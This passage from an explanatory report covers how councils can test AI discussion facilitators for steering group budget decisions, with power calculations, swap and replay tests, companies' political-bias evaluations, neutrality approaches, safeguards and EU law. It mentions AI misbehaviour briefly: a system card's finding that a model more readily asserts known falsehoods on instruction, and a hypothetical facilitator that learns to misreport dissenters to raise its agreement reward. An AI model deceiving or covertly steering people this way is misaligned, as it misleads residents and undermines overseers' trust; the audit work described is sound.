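A council also cannot rely on residents to dislike a facilitator that steers them, since participants in Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment preferred the facilitators that seem to have shifted their donations. None of this work provides direct evidence on whether residents would notice the steering, and the experiments on writing assistants, biased advisers and persuasive chatbots did not have groups make decisions together. To find out, researchers would have to give some panels a facilitator that secretly favours one proposal, then ask each member privately whether it favoured a proposal, which one, and whether it changed their vote. They would also need to ask the same questions of panels with a fair facilitator, because some of those residents will be sure that theirs was biased too.

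## Testing for steering and limiting it

Residents can miss real steering, and some will suspect a fair facilitator, so a council needs tests that don't rely on what participants noticed. The most direct test is to assign panels at random to one of two facilitators and compare the average results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the facilitators, even if nobody anticipated its cause. The comparison doesn't show which of a facilitator's habits made the difference, and it can't detect steering that both facilitators share unless some panels meet without a facilitator.

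### How many panels?

Panels reach different decisions anyway, so small shifts are hard to see. Suppose the library's share of the money varies between panels with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there isn't one. The number of panels they need for each facilitator is then

*2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ shift)².*

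The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, counting shifts in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. The factor of 2 reflects the uncertainty in both averages. For a 5-point shift, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 16, or about 251 panels. Detecting a 1-point shift would take 25 times as many panels.

| Shift in the library's share | Panels per facilitator | Residents needed for two facilitators, at twelve per panel |
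|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | 1,512 |
| 5 points | 251 | 6,024 |
| 2 points | 1,568 | 37,632 |
| 1 point | 6,272 | 150,528 |

A shift of 1 percentage point may still be worth finding. If a thousand towns each use the same program to help divide £1 million, the shift moves £10 million in total.

A single panel cannot show whether its facilitator steered it, because its result could easily be 20 points from the average by chance. Even a large citizens' assembly with twenty tables, ten for each facilitator, could reliably detect only shifts of about 25 points or more. An assembly that uses one program at every table has no comparison group. Councils would therefore have to pool their records and assign facilitators to towns at random. Otherwise, the towns that choose the program may be the ones that already favor libraries, and that preference could be mistaken for the program's effect.

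Records from different towns are hard to pool because the towns discuss different proposals. Auditors can record features that can be compared across towns, such as which proposal came first, which one most members favoured at the start, and which one would leave things as they are. Records from 500 panels could then show that a facilitator steers panels towards whichever proposal comes first. They could not show that it steers panels towards libraries if only three of the panels discussed one.

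Councils can also reduce the number of panels they need by having members divide the money privately before they talk. If a panel's average private division correlates at 0.8 with its final one, the private divisions account for 64% (0.8 squared) of the variance between panels. Adjusting for them cuts the number of panels needed per facilitator from 251 to about 90.

Comparing each group with itself also reduces the number of groups a study needs. In their charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues had every group work under three conditions in random order. By their formula, their second study needed about 264 groups to detect the small effect on agreement they were looking for, and 225 finished. This design did not help with the charities' shares, because each charity came up only once per group. If the women's fund's share varied by 20 points between groups, the roughly 75 groups per condition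 that considered it were enough to reliably detect a shift of about 9 points, but would detect a real shift of 5.5 points only about four times in ten. Studies with so little power also tend to overestimate the effects they do find.

### Testing software without a panel

Software facilitators are easier to test, because an auditor can give them a written discussion and read the reply. In one test, the auditor takes a transcript in which seven residents argue for the library and five for the shelter, swaps "library" and "shelter" throughout, and asks for a summary of each version. If the library gets five sentences when it has more supporters but the shelter gets only three when it does, the software isn't treating them alike. The auditor can repeat this a thousand times in an afternoon, and can swap the speakers' names or dialects in the same way.

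A facilitator that always favours the majority would pass the swap test, because it would favour the library in one version and the shelter in the other. One that favours whatever comes first would also pass, unless the auditor changes the order as well. Some arguments can't be swapped. A failed fire inspection counts against either building, but a plea for more beds makes no sense for a library.

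Auditors can also replay one transcript through several models, stopping at the same point each time to compare what the models say next. Everything before that point is identical, so differences that persist over many repetitions must come from the models. Auditors can test instructions the same way, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did when they traced Grok's bias on abortion to one guideline. They also found that telling Grok to include only context and backstory made more of its claims neutral, while telling it to bring in scientific studies made fewer neutral.

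Replaying a transcript cannot expose a bias that all the models share, and the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues studied leaned in broadly similar directions. It also cannot show how participants would react to a slightly leading question. In a real meeting, the question might change the next ten minutes, or everybody might ignore it.

Comparing each summary with the opinions it summarises is the one check a single assembly can carry out for itself. Members can say how well the summary represents them, or software can score how far it leans, though the scoring needs care. Tsirtsis and colleagues built classifiers to judge whether posts were for or against a topic, but these proved inadequate for Grok's explanations because so many were neutral, and the researchers had to use another LLM as the judge. Most of a facilitator's summaries will sound neutral too, so a council could easily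 run into the same problem.

An accurate summary can also steer. If restating splits did shift money in the charity experiment, comparing the summaries with their source would have revealed no errors. Only an experiment with real panels can establish whether a habit like this changes decisions, but the cheaper tests can help auditors decide which habits to study.

### The companies' own tests

The large AI companies test for political bias, mostly by varying the political side a request comes from. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions of its own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The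 GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, which included GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). Bias appeared mainly in answers to emotional questions, and emotional liberal questions produced more of it than emotional conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That estimate includes answers about recipes and computer code, so the rate in political conversations must be higher.

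Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for the case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for the case for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and well supported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal.

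Readers may distrust the grades Anthropic's own model gives to rival models, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs of answers. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on only 85%. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

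The scores have since risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without added instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of something. The new model also refused fewer political requests (2.1%, down from 5.1%). A Claude model again did the grading.

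### Does a good score predict good facilitation?

All these tests examine single answers to one person. A facilitator writes many messages to several people who disagree, often without being asked a political question. Even for the simpler task of editing posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a model's stated opinions only moderately predict its bias.

The charity experiment gives further reason for doubt. Its facilitator was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of the model that scored highest in Anthropic's 2025 test. Because the models differ, the apparent shift away from the women's fund doesn't contradict that score. But pairs of requests could not have detected the suspected cause, since a model that repeats everyone's figures helps both sides equally.

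Suppliers also add their own instructions to the models in their products. Anthropic says that businesses building on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. Its 2026 system card reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. A council would therefore learn little from the underlying model's test score unless it also tested the product.

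Instructions can help as well. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral and win more trust. This is evidence only of apparent neutrality, and a facilitator can seem neutral while still influencing where the money goes. Part of Anthropic's training has had a similar target, rewarding models for answering so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal.

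A system with a high score is less likely to argue well for one side and badly for the other, which matters if residents ask the facilitator to set out the case for each proposal. A council would have to run the system as a facilitator, with the supplier's instructions in place, to find out whether it favours the first proposal or the majority's.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be politically neutral, however well it scores. They argue that moderate opinions are a political position too, so no point on the spectrum is neutral. The ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Developers also train models on text and ratings from people with biases. A model's word choice is partly random, so even a model that was neutral on average could lean one way in a particular answer.

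This argument is stronger against a chatbot that answers political questions than against a facilitator, which doesn't need to take a political position. A lean that varies at random from one answer to the next influences people without steering them. The point about training is more serious, but it makes neutrality difficult to achieve, not impossible. The point about civility applies fully, because a facilitator that asks people to stay calm has taken a side on how they should argue.

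Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways to get closer to it. Each would run into some difficulty on a council panel:

| Approach | What the system does | Difficulty on a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Residents who want a summary don't get one |
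| Avoidance | Offers related facts without answering | "The library now gets 30%" may sound like a recommendation |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents every reasonable view | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labels a biased answer as biased | Residents still read the biased answer |
| Uniform neutrality | Responds alike to all users and topics | Some residents may need different help |
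| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors the user's own leaning | Residents lean in different directions |
| System transparency | Publishes the system's general leanings | People can know about a bias and still follow it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Leaves users to choose among systems that lean differently | Most current models lean the same way |

They rate the approaches on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control they leave to users, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on control. It probably also suits facilitators best, because a council can check for equal treatment by swapping names but would need hundreds of panels to check effects. But equal treatment won't stop the majority or the first item on the agenda from regularly having an advantage.

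### Safeguards and what they fix

Publishing a facilitator's instructions is the measure with the clearest evidence. The audit of Grok was possible only because X had published Grok's instructions, though reading them alone would not have revealed the bias. A supplier could also publish one set of instructions and use another, so a council should build a copy from the published instructions and compare its replies with the product's.

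Publishing the score that a facilitator learned from would expose a different kind of problem, such as a reward for agreement that favours the majority. The Grok audit doesn't show that this works, because an auditor can delete a sentence and rerun the program within minutes but can't delete part of its training. Openness also has a more basic limit, because a system could be completely open about how it manipulates people and still damage their deliberation, as Enríquez and colleagues point out.

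Using several facilitators with different leanings could help in two ways. If a council assigns them to different panels, their influences may cancel out on average, as those of the partisan moderators at Yale largely did. Each panel would still be steered, though. Alternatively, three programs could summarise the same discussion for one panel. Residents who saw that only one summary mentioned the library's running costs would know that leaving them out was a choice.

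Both methods depend on the systems having different leanings. Fisher and colleagues report that most current models lean liberal, so three products from three companies may all steer people the same way. They also warn that contradictory answers can confuse people and that too many can overload them. They base their case for diversity on an analogy with newspapers, not an experiment. Parisi and colleagues gave groups three models in turn, but did not test whether seeing them side by side protects anyone.

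Evidence is mixed on whether the power to edit or reject summaries limits steering. Critiques made the Habermas Machine's statements more popular, but the views of people writing with a biased assistant shifted even though they could reject every suggestion. Editing rights therefore let people correct mistakes they notice, such as a wrong figure or a missing objection, but do little about an idea that a resident now regards as her own.

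If the panel needs a majority to reject a summary, seven residents can keep one that misrepresents the other five. A better rule might let any member attach a sentence that the software cannot remove, so that the five could record their objection without winning a vote.

Human review can catch omissions if the reviewer attended the meeting. DemocracyNext recommends it for machine summaries, but bases this on practitioners' experience. The disagreement among Anthropic's human graders suggests that reviewers will differ over what counts as even-handed. A reviewer who reads one summary is also no more able than a resident to detect a slight bias that shows up only across hundreds of summaries. Reviewers would be more useful if the council gave them the pooled results and told them which patterns to look for.

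Disclosure makes steering visible but may not weaken it. Warnings have partly protected people against a persuasive chatbot, but not against a biased writing assistant. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would show a system's leanings on economic and social questions and list possible sources of those leanings, such as its training data and the people who rated its answers. They leave open what the label should contain and who should decide.

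A useful label for a facilitator program would describe its measured effects, because a warning that "this program may be biased" gives residents nothing to act on. If the label said that panels give about four points more to the proposal the program takes first, the council could draw lots for the order, which would remove the advantage even if no resident read the label. Somebody must first run enough panels to get that figure.

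### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act already bans some AI manipulation. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. This must also be reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or somebody else.

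The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) have a later date, 29 July 2025.

Because the article covers an "objective or effect", a supplier cannot escape it merely by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's decision. DLA Piper reads the draft guidelines as going further and requiring no human intent to deceive, as long as the system itself uses the forbidden techniques. A facilitator that learned to misreport what dissenters said, because this raised its score for agreement, might therefore meet the condition about techniques even if its makers neither knew of this nor wanted it.

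Most accidental steering would probably fall outside the ban. An alphabetical list that favours the shelter may change a decision, but it is hard to call the list subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative, and it doesn't obviously impair anyone's ability to decide. The condition about harm is another obstacle. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official explanation of its purpose, mentions in particular important adverse effects on health or financial interests. Someone who sleeps in her car because the shelter lost its funding has suffered such harm, but a regulator would have to show that the facilitator's technique was reasonably likely to cause it.

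Tsirtsis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about biased rewriting, which they consider problematic but legal. Their analysis is incomplete, since they describe the AI Act as not yet in force and do not discuss Article 5. More helpfully, they note that the Act classes systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them, and that this brings duties that include testing for bias. Intention does matter for this rule, and a product sold as a neutral facilitator has no such declared purpose.

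The Act also requires organisations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. This requirement does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. So if an official checks and signs off an AI-generated report on a panel, the council may not have to disclose to readers that AI wrote it. Residents who want both human review and disclosure will have to ask for both.

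Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to providing what an audit of steering needs. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess risks to civic debate, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Facilitation software for town councils is unlikely ever to have that many users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and that how the law relates to the AI Act's ban still needs clarifying.

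A council that wants protection from accidental steering would therefore do better to write it into the purchase contract. The contract could require the supplier to publish its instructions and training score, keep records in a form that other towns can pool, and let the council assign facilitators by lot. It should also cover updates, because if the supplier replaces the underlying model halfway through an audit, the council is left with evidence from 251 panels about a program that is no longer in use.
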